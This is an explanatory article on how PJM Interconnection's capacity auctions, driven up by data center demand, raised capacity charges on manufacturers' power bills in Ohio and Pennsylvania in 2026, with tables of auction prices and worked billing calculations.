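# How PJM capacity charges raised power bills for Rust Belt manufacturers in 2026

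## What is a capacity charge?

A capacity charge is one of the items on an industrial power bill. Reuters reported in July 2026 that factories in Ohio and Pennsylvania were paying several times what they had paid before in capacity charges. The main cause was demand from data centers, which had raised the price of capacity across the region that the grid operator PJM Interconnection serves.

A capacity charge is a customer's share of the cost of keeping enough power supply on call. Generators receive the money for being available, even if they seldom run. A gas turbine that starts up only in heat waves and cold snaps sells little electricity over a year, but the grid needs it in those hours. PJM (2024) describes the arrangement as payment "for the promise to produce electricity when called upon". Customers can also sell a promise to use less power when PJM asks, which is known as demand response.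 Capacity charges make up about a tenth of a typical household bill and can reach three times that share for a manufacturer, according to manufacturers, attorneys and energy experts whom Reuters interviewed.

### PJM and its regulators

PJM runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power markets in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM's *Who We Are* puts the area's population at more than 67 million. Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, Delaware, Virginia and West Virginia are wholly or mostly inside the territory. *Electric Power Markets*, an older page from the federal regulator, lists Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Kentucky, North Carolina and Tennessee as only partly covered. Other companies own the lines and power plants, so PJM (2024) compares its work to air traffic control.

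The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves PJM's market rules because it has authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It does not regulate retail sales or approve the construction of power plants, according to PJM's outline of the commission's role. The states handle those matters.

This split limits what a state can do about the capacity price. Under a 2011 New Jersey law, utilities signed 15-year contracts with developers of new plants. The contracts fixed the price of capacity, and the plants also had to sell into PJM's auction. Federal courts struck the program down because it in effect set a wholesale price, which only FERC may do. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes the case.

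### The parts of a power bill

An industrial bill combines charges for several different services.

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The electricity the customer uses | PJM's wholesale energy market, or a contract with a supplier |
| Capacity | Commitments to supply power, or cut use, when the grid needs it | PJM's capacity auctions, under rules that FERC approves |
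| Transmission | High-voltage lines that carry power over long distances | Rates that FERC approves |
| Distribution | Local wires, poles and substations | Rates that the state utility commission approves |
| Riders | Specific extra costs, such as efficiency programs or storm repairs | Surcharges that the state utility commission approves |

Capacity is measured in megawatts (MW), the unit for how much power a customer draws at a given moment. Energy is measured in megawatt-hours, the unit for how much electricity the customer uses over time. A factory that draws 1 MW around the clock uses 24 megawatt-hours a day and pays for all of that energy.

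In PJM's auction, a megawatt-day is one megawatt of capacity that stays available for one day. Suppose the capacity price is $100 per megawatt-day and a factory that draws 1 MW around the clock has to pay for 1 MW of capacity. It owes $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, which is about $4.17 for each megawatt-hour it uses. If the factory cuts back to one eight-hour shift that still draws 1 MW and includes the hours when the grid is busiest, its energy use falls by two-thirds, but its capacity charge stays at $100 a day, which is now $12.50 for each megawatt-hour.

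### How the base auction sets the price

PJM buys capacity for one delivery year at a time, from 1 June to 31 May. It buys most of it in a base auction, adjusts the amount in smaller auctions later, and passes the cost to the utilities and retail suppliers that serve customers. PJM normally holds the base auction three years before the delivery year. Disputes over market rules delayed several auctions, and PJM held the most recent one, in July 2026, only about 23 months ahead. Lahvis and colleagues expect the usual timing to return in May 2027, though that is under challenge. *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (Howland, 2026) reports that the utility company Exelon asked FERC in November to order a "prompt" auction, one held shortly before the delivery year.

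PJM first forecasts peak demand. Its statistical models draw on past weather, expected economic growth, trends in appliance use and the spread of rooftop solar. Utilities then report large new loads that the models would miss, and PJM reviews them before adding them to the forecast. Most expected data center demand enters the forecast this way. Lahvis and colleagues note that the timing and size of this demand are highly uncertain.

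PJM then adds a reserve margin, because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong. To set the margin, it simulates 40,300 years of grid operation, using 31 years of weather records, and adjusts the reserves until shortages occur on one day in ten years. For 2028/29, this gave a margin of 20% above the forecast peak. The one-in-ten standard dates to papers from the 1940s. Critics point out that it measures how often shortages happen but not how large they are or how long they last, and that it may require more reliability than some customers would choose to pay for.

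PJM discounts each plant's rated output according to how reliably plants of its type perform when the grid is most at risk. The result is the plant's accredited capacity. For 2027/28, PJM counted 70 MW from a 100 MW battery that can discharge for eight hours, because adding the battery would reduce expected shortages as much as adding 70 MW from a plant that never failed. A year earlier, it counted 62 MW. No type of plant gets full credit. New ratings can therefore change the amount of capacity PJM counts even if no one builds or closes a plant. Some market participants have called the method a "black box", while a consultancy that PJM hired to review it found it generally reasonable.

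These pieces combine into the reliability requirement, the amount of accredited capacity that PJM wants to have. PJM (2026) gives the formula in its capacity market manual, and it amounts to this:

reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation factor

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the requirement at 156,013 MW, which implies a forecast peak of about 166,000 MW. Adding 20% to that peak gives roughly 199,000 MW of rated output, and multiplying by the average accreditation factor of about 78% gives about 156,000 MW. The requirement is lower than the peak because PJM rates each type of plant by how much one more unit would help in the riskiest hours, and those ratings add up to less than the whole fleet can deliver together.

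Owners of existing power plants must, with some exceptions, offer their capacity into the auction, while providers of demand response can choose whether to take part. Each offer states the lowest price the seller will accept for a one-year commitment. A company with many plants could profit by inflating its offers, so the rules cap the offers of sellers with market power at roughly the cost of keeping a plant open for the year, less what the plant earns from selling energy and other services. In July 2026 PJM applied these caps to all existing generation.

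PJM draws the auction's demand curve on customers' behalf, because most of them pay retail rates that shield them from wholesale price spikes and so have little reason to cut back when supply is short. In the version first used for 2028/29, the price is at its maximum when accredited capacity is 99% of the requirement or less. It falls to half the maximum at 101.5% and to zero at 106%. PJM bases the maximum on the estimated cost of building a new gas turbine plant, minus part of what the plant would earn in other markets. Since the auction for 2026/27, a temporary price cap and floor have overridden the curve.

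PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until supply meets the demand curve, and it pays every accepted seller the same price. Supporters of this design argue that it encourages owners to offer at their true cost, since an owner who asks for more may lose the sale and one who asks for less may sell at a loss. Critics object that when the price is high enough to attract a new plant, PJM also pays it to every old plant that would have stayed open for less. There is some support for this objection in estimates by the market monitor, the independent firm that reviews PJM's markets. It put the 2025 cost of keeping various types of plant open at between $79 per megawatt-day for solar and $149 for combined-cycle gas. Even the highest estimate is less than half the latest auction price. But the gap overstates what customers would save if PJM paid each seller only its own offer, because sellers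 would stop offering at cost and try to guess the highest price PJM would accept.

The price can also differ by location. When power lines cannot carry enough capacity into a zone, PJM must accept more expensive offers from inside it, and all sellers there receive the higher price. PJM's *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region* reports that in the auction for 2025/26, the Baltimore area and the Dominion zone in Virginia and North Carolina cleared at higher prices than the rest of the region. Both had too little supply of their own and limited room to import more. PJM tests several Ohio and Pennsylvania zones separately, including Cleveland and Dayton, but in July 2026 every zone cleared at the same price.

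### Why a small shortage moves the price so far

The demand curve is steep near the requirement, where the price falls by half the maximum as supply increases by 2.5% of the requirement, or about 3,900 MW in a region that needs 156,000 MW. A 1% change in supply therefore moves the price by about a fifth of the maximum, as does a 1% change in the demand forecast, because the requirement rises and falls with the forecast. The same price applies to all the capacity PJM buys, so each extra dollar per megawatt-day adds about $50 million a year to the total cost.

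Supply responds to higher prices more slowly here than in most markets. Developers need sites, permits and equipment, and 23 months is too short to build a large power plant from scratch. Construction costs have also risen. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate of $1,100 per kilowatt for a new gas plant in 2022 and current estimates as high as $3,000. In the July 2026 auction, new plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied 525 MW, about 0.3% of the requirement. PJM ended up 6,831 MW short, with less than 96% of the capacity it wanted. That is well within the range where the demand curve calls for the maximum price, but the temporary cap set the price instead.

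### What the price is for

A power plant may not earn enough from selling energy alone to stay open, and a developer may not earn enough to build a new one, even when the grid needs both. Economists call this problem "missing money". The capacity price should make up the difference, and it should fall when supply is plentiful so that inefficient plants retire. In an earlier market, PJM's members traded capacity by the day, but prices stayed near zero, too low to pay for new plants, and PJM replaced it with the present auction in 2007.

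New Jersey's regulator opposed the change, arguing that a price that lasts only one year is too volatile to finance a plant that takes decades to pay off. FERC rejected the objection, and auction results supported its decision for a long time. According to PJM, the auction for 2027/28, held in December 2025, was the first to miss the reliability requirement. But for much of that period the region had a surplus and little need for new plants.

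The old objection looks stronger now that demand is growing fast. PJM concluded in May 2026 that a one-year price no longer brings in enough supply. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who argues that the system attracts neither new capacity nor demand response. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the auction's design. The temporary cap holds the price below what the demand curve would allow, and PJM warns that this can reduce investment. Yet a higher price would not shorten the wait for permits or turbines. The price does better at keeping existing plants open. The market monitor estimates that the 2025/26 price covered the cost of staying open for most types of existing plant, while the previous year's price did not.

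Under PJM's Fixed Resource Requirement, a utility can avoid the auction by submitting a plan to cover all the demand in its service area with plants it owns or has under contract. These plans accounted for 10,864 MW in 2028/29, about 7% of the capacity PJM secured. The option is open only to utilities that supply capacity to every customer in their area, which effectively rules it out in states where customers can choose their power supplier, such as Ohio and Pennsylvania. Suppliers there can still own plants or sign contracts to offset what they pay, but they must take part in the auction.

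## How high did capacity prices go, and when did customers start paying them?

The price in PJM's base auction rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26 and $329.17 for 2026/27. It has stayed close to that level in the two auctions since, because a temporary cap keeps it from going higher. Each price takes effect on 1 June, when its delivery year begins. The figures below come from PJM's report on the July 2026 auction.

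| Delivery year | Price took effect | Price per megawatt-day | Total auction value | Reserve margin secured (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | June 2018 | $164.77 | $10.9 billion | 19.8% (16.1%) |
| 2019/20 | June 2019 | $100.00 | $7.0 billion | 22.4% (16.0%) |
| 2020/21 | June 2020 | $76.53 | $7.0 billion | 23.3% (15.5%) |
| 2021/22 | June 2021 | $140.00 | $9.3 billion | 21.5% (14.7%) |
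| 2022/23 | June 2022 | $50.00 | $3.9 billion | 19.9% (14.9%) |
| 2023/24 | June 2023 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion | 20.3% (14.9%) |
| 2024/25 | June 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) |
| 2025/26 | June 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | June 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | June 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) |
| 2028/29 | June 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) |

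Some zones paid more than these region-wide prices. In 2024/25 the region-wide price accounts for only about $1.6 billion of the $2.2 billion total, and higher prices in some zones account for the rest. In 2025/26 the price was $466.35 in the Baltimore area and $444.26 in the Dominion zone. It fell in both zones in June 2026, while it rose by 22% in Ohio, Pennsylvania and the rest of the region.

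### When each price reached bills

PJM sets capacity prices well before customers start paying them. It announced the $329.17 price in July 2025, when many customers were noticing much higher bills. Those bills reflected the $269.92 price, which was set a year earlier and took effect in June 2025. The $329.17 price did not take effect until June 2026, so it was still new when Reuters reported on factories' costs that July. The July 2026 auction will not affect bills until June 2028.

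At these prices, a factory that has to pay for 1 MW of capacity pays about $10,600 for 2024/25, $98,500 for 2025/26 and $120,100 for 2026/27. Most of the increase therefore came in June 2025. The price rises another 1.3% in June 2027, then falls 2.5% in June 2028.

Calendar-year averages make these price changes look more gradual, because each year has five months at one price and seven at the next. Weighted by days, the price averaged about $31 in 2024, $170 in 2025 and $305 in 2026. A factory's capacity costs will therefore be about 80% higher in 2026 than in 2025, even though the price rose only 22% between the two delivery years.

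Customers also had little warning, because PJM held the 2025/26 and 2026/27 auctions only about ten months before delivery instead of the usual three years. It held the next auction about 18 months ahead.

### How large the increase was

The capacity price rose more than elevenfold (1,038%), from $28.92 to $329.17. The increase is this large mainly because the 2024/25 starting price was lower than any in the previous eight years, including the $59.37 for 2016/17 and $120.00 for 2017/18 listed in PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). The price has about doubled since 2018/19.

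Measuring the rise from 2018/19 makes it look smaller, because that year had the highest price between 2016/17 and 2024/25. The average price over that period was about $86. The current price is nearly four times that, before adjusting for inflation.

Earlier prices were low partly because supply was plentiful. Sellers offered about 8,500 MW more than PJM accepted for 2024/25, but about 1,000 MW more for the following year. Supply alone doesn't set the price, which also depends on what sellers ask for and where PJM draws the demand curve. PJM exceeded its reserve target by more in 2018/19 than in 2024/25, yet the 2018/19 price was more than five times as high.

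PJM has used a stricter method to rate power plants since 2025/26, which complicates comparisons with earlier years. Partly because of this change, the amount of accredited capacity has fallen, and PJM bought a fifth less of it in the auction for 2026/27 than in the one for 2018/19. As a result, the auction's total value rose by only about half between those years, from $10.9 billion to $16.1 billion, while the price doubled. The total is the better guide to what customers as a group owed, but it works less well for comparisons with 2024/25. The Dominion zone was outside the auction from 2022/23 to 2024/25, so the $2.2 billion total for 2024/25 leaves out most of its demand.

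### The price cap and floor

The cap settled a dispute between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. In December 2024 Shapiro filed a complaint with FERC, arguing that the maximum price on PJM's demand curve would cost customers billions of dollars without bringing in new plants, because developers could not build them in time. Early in 2025 he and PJM agreed on a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, which protects plant owners if prices collapse. FERC approved both.

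The agreement covered the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions (PJM, 2025). PJM's board later decided to seek the same limits for two more delivery years, according to a March 2026 order from FERC (2026). The commission approved the extension at the end of April. In *FERC extends PJM electricity price cap into 2030*, Camacho (2026) describes the decision as a win for the White House and the region's governors, led by Shapiro.

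The cap is $256.75 per megawatt of rated output. PJM converts it to accredited capacity by dividing it by the rating of a reference gas plant. The cap was $329.17 with a rating of 78%, $333.44 with 77%, and $325.00 with 79%. All three auctions under the cap ended at it, so the small price changes after 2026/27 come entirely from new ratings for the reference plant. The 2.5% fall that PJM announced in July 2026 does not mean that capacity had become less scarce.

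PJM has also rerun each auction with the same offers but without the cap and floor.

| Delivery year | Actual price | Simulated price without the cap and floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 ($542.83 in the Dominion zone) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 ($776.69 in the Chicago zone) |

On these figures, the cap saves a factory about $21,700 per megawatt of capacity it has to pay for in 2026/27, and about $83,800 per megawatt in 2028/29. The difference across the whole 2028/29 auction is $13.3 billion.

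PJM cautions that it does not know how sellers would have changed their offers without the cap. For 2028/29, this uncertainty probably matters little to the region-wide price. Supply was so low that, without the cap, the price would have been at the demand curve's maximum unless sellers had offered more than 5,000 MW of additional capacity. New plants and upgrades supplied about a tenth of that in the actual auction.

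It is harder to say whether the cap has made the shortage worse. In the auction for 2027/28, PJM rejected 810 MW of offers because they were priced above the cap, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). Accepting them would have reduced the shortage by about an eighth. In July 2026, the simulation without a cap bought only 77 MW more than the real auction. Neither figure includes projects that developers never proposed because they expected the cap to hold prices down, which is the effect on investment PJM warns about.

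### The July 2026 auction

In July 2026 the auction secured 138,318 MW of accredited capacity for 2028/29. Capacity that utilities supply outside the auction brought the total to 149,182 MW, still 6,831 MW short of the requirement. PJM had fallen short by a similar amount in the auction for 2027/28, after meeting the requirement for 2026/27 with only 139 MW to spare.

The auction bought 3,733 MW more than the previous one, but little of this was new capacity. PJM says the total rose mainly because existing plants received better ratings and owners held back less capacity. Rated output across the region grew by only 1,294 MW. Accredited gas capacity rose by 5,639 MW, partly because of the new ratings and partly because some coal plants had switched to gas. Coal capacity fell by 2,941 MW.

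The 525 MW of new supply came from new plants (317 MW) and upgrades (208 MW). The total was down from 774 MW in the previous auction and 2,669 MW in July 2025, even though the price was at the cap each time. This is weak evidence about how developers respond to high prices, because PJM held all three auctions less than two years before delivery.

The requirement rose by 3,613 MW. About a third of that came from a higher demand forecast, which PJM attributes largely to data centers and other large new loads. The rest came from the improved plant ratings, which raise both the requirement and the supply.

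A shortfall in the auction means that the grid would operate with a reserve margin of 14.7% instead of 20%, and that shortages would be more likely than the standard of one day in ten years allows. It does not mean that PJM expects to run out of power. PJM still has time to buy more capacity before June 2028, in its smaller auctions or through a special backstop procurement. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM postponed the backstop procurement in September after FERC approved only part of the plan.

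Under PJM's rules, when an auction leaves reserves more than one percentage point below the target, PJM must investigate the cause. After three such auctions in a row, it must hold a backstop auction, and there have now been two. Customers pay the capped price for less reliability than PJM set out to buy. PJM estimates that meeting the requirement at that price would have added $0.8 billion to the total.

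### Why $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers

PJM calculates the $16.4 billion by multiplying the capacity it bought by the price. Customers as a whole will pay less than that, because many utilities and suppliers also sell capacity. For example, a utility might need 100 MW for its customers and own plants that sell 60 MW in the auction. It pays the auction price on 100 MW and receives it on 60 MW, so a higher price raises its net cost on only 40 MW. A long-term contract at a fixed price has a similar effect. Customers benefit only if the utility or supplier passes the savings on to them.

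PJM (2026) makes this point in its announcement of the July result. But its *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024) called that auction's $14.7 billion the "total cost to load", meaning the cost to customers, and people have cited such figures as if they were bills. The $16.4 billion also excludes capacity that utilities supply outside the auction, from plants their customers still have to pay for.

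Totals for several years also include charges that customers have not yet paid. Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that the last four auctions add up to $63.6 billion, nearly half of which the market monitor attributes to data centers. Those auctions cover the four delivery years from June 2025 to May 2029. By the start of December 2026, only the first year and a half had passed, accounting for about $23 billion of auction value and leaving about $41 billion yet to reach customers' bills.

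### The auction for 2029/30

As of 5 December 2026, there was no capacity price for 2029/30 because PJM's auction was not due to open until 9 December. Consumer advocates in five states have asked FERC to postpone the auction because they believe the forecast includes data centers that may never be built, but PJM wants to go ahead, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

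The price will probably reach the cap again if PJM keeps its current forecast. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives a forecast peak of 171,916 MW, 3.6% higher than for 2028/29, and a reliability requirement of 158,712 MW. To meet that requirement, PJM would need about 9,500 MW more than it secured in July. The reference gas plant's rating has fallen from 79% to 76%, which raises the cap to $337.83 and the floor to $181.91.

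The floor limits how much relief factories would get if data center demand fell short of expectations. Even if supply recovered completely, the base auction price for 2029/30 could not fall below $181.91, more than six times the 2024/25 price. The earliest delivery year without a floor begins in June 2030, unless PJM and FERC extend the price limits again.

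## How does the auction price become a charge on a factory's bill?

PJM bills electricity suppliers for capacity, and they pass the cost on to factories and their other customers. A factory's charge depends on the auction price and on how much power the factory drew during a few hot afternoons the summer before. Its supply contract determines how soon a change in the auction price affects its bill.

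### How PJM divides the cost among zones

PJM splits its region into zones, most of which match the territory of one utility or of several with the same owner. Each zone pays for a share of the capacity PJM buys, in proportion to its forecast peak demand. PJM's *Overview of RPM Cost Allocation* (Bruno, 2026) gives an example in which PJM buys 140,000 MW for a forecast peak of 150,000 MW. A zone with a forecast peak of 15,000 MW, a tenth of the total, pays for 14,000 MW.

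PJM updates these shares with a newer forecast shortly before the delivery year. Between the base auction and March 2026, the Dominion zone's obligation rose by 2.9%, to 22,774 MW, while that of the PPL zone in Pennsylvania fell by 3.9%, to 6,732 MW, according to PJM's *2026/2027 RPM Third Incremental Auction Results* (2026). The obligation of the zone that contains FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities fell by 0.5%. Zones where demand is growing fastest thus take on more of the total, which gives customers elsewhere some protection, although they still pay the higher price that the growth helped to set.

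Existing customers in a zone can end up paying for new ones. When utilities report large new loads, PJM adds them to the capacity obligation of the area where it expects them. If the utility does not assign the extra demand to a particular supplier, PJM spreads it across all the suppliers in that area. In another of Bruno's examples, which uses hypothetical numbers, three suppliers each serve 40 MW of peak demand, and the forecast adds 20 MW of new load. PJM then bills each supplier for 46.7 MW, a sixth more than before, though their own customers have not changed. A forecast alone can therefore raise a factory's charge, even if the capacity price stays the same.

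### Peak load share and the five peak hours

The local utility divides the zone's peak among its customers. PJM calls each customer's share a peak load contribution, and many in the industry call it a capacity tag or ticket. Most utilities calculate it from the customer's average use during PJM's five peak hours.

According to *RPM Cost Allocation Education* (Bruno, 2025), PJM picks these hours from the five non-holiday weekdays with the highest peaks from June through September. Before ranking the days, PJM adds back its estimate of the demand that customers cut at its request, because otherwise a day on which demand response worked well might drop off the list.

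For Penelec, a FirstEnergy utility in Pennsylvania, the peaks that set the charges for 2026/27 were these:

| Date | Peak hour |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 5–6 p.m. |
| 24 June 2025 | 5–6 p.m. |
| 25 June 2025 | 2–3 p.m. |
| 28 July 2025 | 5–6 p.m. |
| 29 July 2025 | 5–6 p.m. |

PJM usually releases the peak hours in mid-October, and by the end of the month it calculates what each zone's peak would have been in normal weather. Utilities must assign the shares by 31 December, and they take effect the following June. The delay can be costly for a factory whose output is falling. If it shut a production line in September 2025, the line's power use that summer would still count toward its capacity charge until the end of May 2027.

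Utilities scale customers' metered use so that the shares add up to the zone's weather-adjusted peak. FirstEnergy's *Summary of Reconciliation Factors & Default Peak Load Shares* gives a factor of 0.9788 for Penelec, so a factory that averaged 1,000 kilowatts (kW) in the five hours has a share of about 979 kW. A new customer has no record from the previous summer, so Penelec gives it the average share for its class. That average is between 2.0 and 2.6 kW for homes, depending on the type of service, and 4,855 kW for large industrial customers. At West Penn Power, another FirstEnergy utility in Pennsylvania, the average for large industrial customers is 8,088 kW.

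Penelec divides transmission costs using different hours from those used for capacity costs. The hours that set its 2026 transmission charges all fell in January and February 2025. The average large industrial customer's transmission share is 6,071 kW, a quarter more than its capacity share. Different scaling accounts for part of the gap. Some of the rest may come from factories that use less power on summer afternoons to lower their capacity charge.

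PJM leaves the exact method to each utility, and some methods are easier to check than others. According to PJM's *THEO, PLC & NSPL Methodology Inventory*, the procedures of FirstEnergy's utilities are in PJM's tariff, and Duquesne Light's are in its state tariff. Dayton Power and Light and Duke Energy Ohio provide theirs only on request.

### The billing formula

PJM calculates what each supplier owes every day and sends a bill every week. Its capacity market manual gives the formula for the supplier's obligation, and a supplier that passes capacity through at cost can apply the same formula to a single factory:

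daily obligation = peak load share × zonal scaling factor × forecast pool requirement

capacity charge = daily obligation × zonal capacity price × days in the billing period

| Factor | What it is | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load share | The factory's part of the summer peak, in kilowatts or megawatts | The local utility, before the delivery year |
| Zonal scaling factor | An adjustment for growth in the zone's demand since that summer, and for any difference between what PJM needed and what it bought | PJM, after the last auction for the delivery year |
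| Forecast pool requirement | The accredited capacity PJM needs for each megawatt of forecast peak demand | PJM, before each auction |
| Zonal capacity price | The average price of capacity in the zone across all auctions for the delivery year | PJM, after the last auction |

To get the scaling factor, PJM divides the zone's obligation by the product of the zone's weather-adjusted peak and the forecast pool requirement. PJM later multiplies by the forecast pool requirement, so it cancels out. In effect, a factory that accounts for 0.01% of its zone's peak pays for 0.01% of the zone's capacity.

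Some bills include further adjustments. *Capacity Costs*, a 2019 guide from the retail supplier AEP Energy, describes a small daily correction that keeps suppliers' shares in line with the zone's total, and a weather factor that the utility AEP Ohio applied separately instead of including it in customers' shares. The weather factor fell from 1.075 to 0.997 in June 2019, which alone cut customers' capacity charges by about 7%.

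The zonal price usually stays close to the base auction price, because PJM buys little in the later auctions. The last auction for 2026/27 cleared at $164.70, half the base price, but PJM bought only 285 MW there. The final price was $329.08 in every zone. (PJM's report on that auction lists the base price as $329.43, not the $329.17 it had announced, a difference too small to matter for bills.)

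Where a zone's price is higher than the rest of the region's, suppliers get a credit for the cheaper capacity they import. In Bruno's example, the price is $200 inside the zone and $150 outside. The zone imports 4,000 of the 14,000 MW it needs, so suppliers pay an average of about $186. Prices also differed between zones in 2024/25, when the Cincinnati area and much of Pennsylvania paid more than $28.92, according to PJM's *2024/2025 RPM Base Residual Auction Results*. Charges for factories there have risen by a smaller percentage from that higher starting price.

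### Why charges rose less than the auction price

The forecast pool requirement is the reserve margin restated in accredited capacity, as FERC described it in a January 2024 order. PJM multiplies it by the forecast peak to get the reliability requirement. The values below come from PJM's *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* and *2026/2027 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2025).

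| Delivery year | Reserve margin | Average accreditation | Forecast pool requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 14.7% | 95.0% | 1.0894 |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 79.7% | 0.9387 |
| 2026/27 | 19.1% | 77.0% | 0.9170 |

The stricter method for rating power plants caused the sharp fall in 2025/26. PJM used to discount the average plant's capacity by about 5% for breakdowns. It now discounts it by about 20% and measures the region's needs in the same smaller units. The reliability requirement fell by 12% that year, even though the forecast peak rose by 2.2%.

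A factory now pays for 0.917 MW of capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, down from about 1.09 MW in 2024/25. As a result, the charge per megawatt of peak demand rose about 9.6-fold between 2024/25 and 2026/27, while the auction price rose 11.4-fold. The difference is not a saving, because the new method also reduced how much capacity existing power plants could sell.

PJM revises these values before the delivery year, sometimes only slightly. For 2025/26, PJM's *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)* (Bruno, 2025) proposed a change from 0.9387 to 0.9380. The change for 2024/25 may have been larger. PJM's report on the July 2026 auction lists a reserve target of 17.7% for 2024/25, which would put the factor at about 1.12 and make the increase since then about 9.3-fold.

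### What 1 MW of peak demand costs

Suppose a factory has a peak load share of 1 MW and the zonal scaling factor is 1. For a 30-day month in 2026/27, its capacity charge is 1 × 1 × 0.917 × $329.17 × 30, or $9,055. The table gives the same calculation for earlier years and shows the charge per unit of energy the factory uses. At a load factor of 100%, the factory draws 1 MW around the clock. At 50%, it still draws 1 MW in the five peak hours but averages 0.5 MW.

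| Delivery year | Auction price per megawatt-day | Charge for 30 days | Cost per megawatt-hour, 100% load factor | Cost per megawatt-hour, 50% load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $945 | $1.31 | $2.63 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $7,601 | $10.56 | $21.11 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $9,055 | $12.58 | $25.15 |

Dividing the auction price by 24, a common shortcut, overstates the hourly charge by about 9% for a factory with a steady load because it leaves out the forecast pool requirement. For 2026/27, the shortcut gives $13.72 per megawatt-hour. Over a year, the factory in the example pays about $110,200, compared with $120,100 for a full megawatt of accredited capacity.

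The scaling factor is rarely exactly 1. If PJM expects a zone's peak to be 3% higher than the previous summer's and buys just enough capacity to meet its requirement, the factor is about 1.03, which adds around $270 to the monthly charge. A shortfall in the auction lowers the factor, because PJM can charge customers only for capacity it has bought.

A factory's capacity charge depends on when it uses power, so load factor is an imperfect guide to its costs. Two factories with a load factor of 50% can pay very different amounts if one runs during the day and the other at night. The night-shift factory could have a peak load share close to zero.

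### Pass-through and fixed-price contracts

Some supply contracts pass capacity through at cost. The supplier bills the factory using PJM's formula, and the price changes every June. Under such a contract, the example factory's monthly charge would have risen from $945 to $7,601 on 1 June 2025. The factory takes this risk but avoids the premium that suppliers add when they guarantee a price. AEP Energy presented pass-through contracts as a way to lower costs in 2019, when capacity was cheap and it was hard to foresee how much a customer might lose.

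Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier includes its estimate of capacity costs in a single rate per kilowatt-hour. The estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose a factory signed a three-year contract in January 2024. The auction for 2025/26 was still six months away, so the supplier had to guess the price for more than half the term. If it assumed $50 per megawatt-day, it collected about $2 per megawatt-hour from a factory with steady demand for capacity that cost it more than $10. The supplier bears that loss, unless it owns power plants or had bought capacity in advance.

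The factory's protection ends when it renews its contract. The new rate will reflect current capacity prices, and the whole increase may arrive at once, more than a year after it reached factories with pass-through contracts. Similar factories can therefore report very different capacity charges for the same year, depending on when their contracts expired.

A fixed-price contract may also allow increases, because many supply contracts have a change-of-law clause that lets the supplier pass on costs resulting from new rules. A supplier could argue that PJM's new accreditation method was a rule change that caused part of the increase in the auction price. A high auction price alone is not a change in the law. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the wording of the contract and when the parties signed it.

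The type of contract also affects who benefits when a factory uses less power in the peak hours. If the contract passes capacity charges through, the factory gets the full saving from the following June. Under a fixed rate, the supplier's costs fall first, and the factory benefits only if the contract credits it or it negotiates a better rate at renewal.

### Default service

Customers who do not choose a supplier get default service from their utility. In Pennsylvania, the largest of these customers generally pay an hourly market price for energy and a separate capacity charge based on their share of peak load, so they are about as exposed as factories with pass-through contracts. Smaller customers pay a rate that the utility resets periodically. News From The States reports that some Pennsylvania utilities raised these rates by up to 20%, but notes that the link between the auction price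 and customers' bills is indirect.

Ohio's utilities generally buy default supply in their own auctions. Wholesale suppliers bid a fixed price, which includes capacity, to serve a share of a utility's default customers. The utilities blend the results of several auctions, some held well before delivery, which smooths the rate but does not remove the capacity cost. A supplier that bids before PJM has set the capacity price has to estimate it, and is likely to bid higher to cover the risk.

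### Who is shielded by self-supply

Customers whose supplier owns as much capacity as they need still pay for the plants, but that cost does not jump with the auction price. The clearest cases are utilities that use the Fixed Resource Requirement, which accounted for about 8% of the capacity PJM secured for 2026/27. Regulated utilities that own plants and take part in the auction can offer similar protection if state regulators credit customers with what the plants earn.

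Few factories in Ohio and Pennsylvania are in this position, though some buy from municipal utilities or cooperatives that own plants. Most buy from retail suppliers. It doesn't help them much if the supplier's parent company owns generators, because the company can sell the capacity at the auction price and has little reason to charge a factory less. A factory can protect itself more directly by running its own generator during the five peak hours, so that it draws less from the grid and gets a smaller peak load share.

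### Why capacity takes up more of a factory's bill than a home's

Homes tend to use power less evenly than factories, and much of their demand comes on hot afternoons when air conditioners are running. For example, a home with a peak load share of 2.5 kW that uses 900 kilowatt-hours in 30 days pays about $22.60 for capacity at the 2026/27 price, or 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A factory with a steady load pays 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

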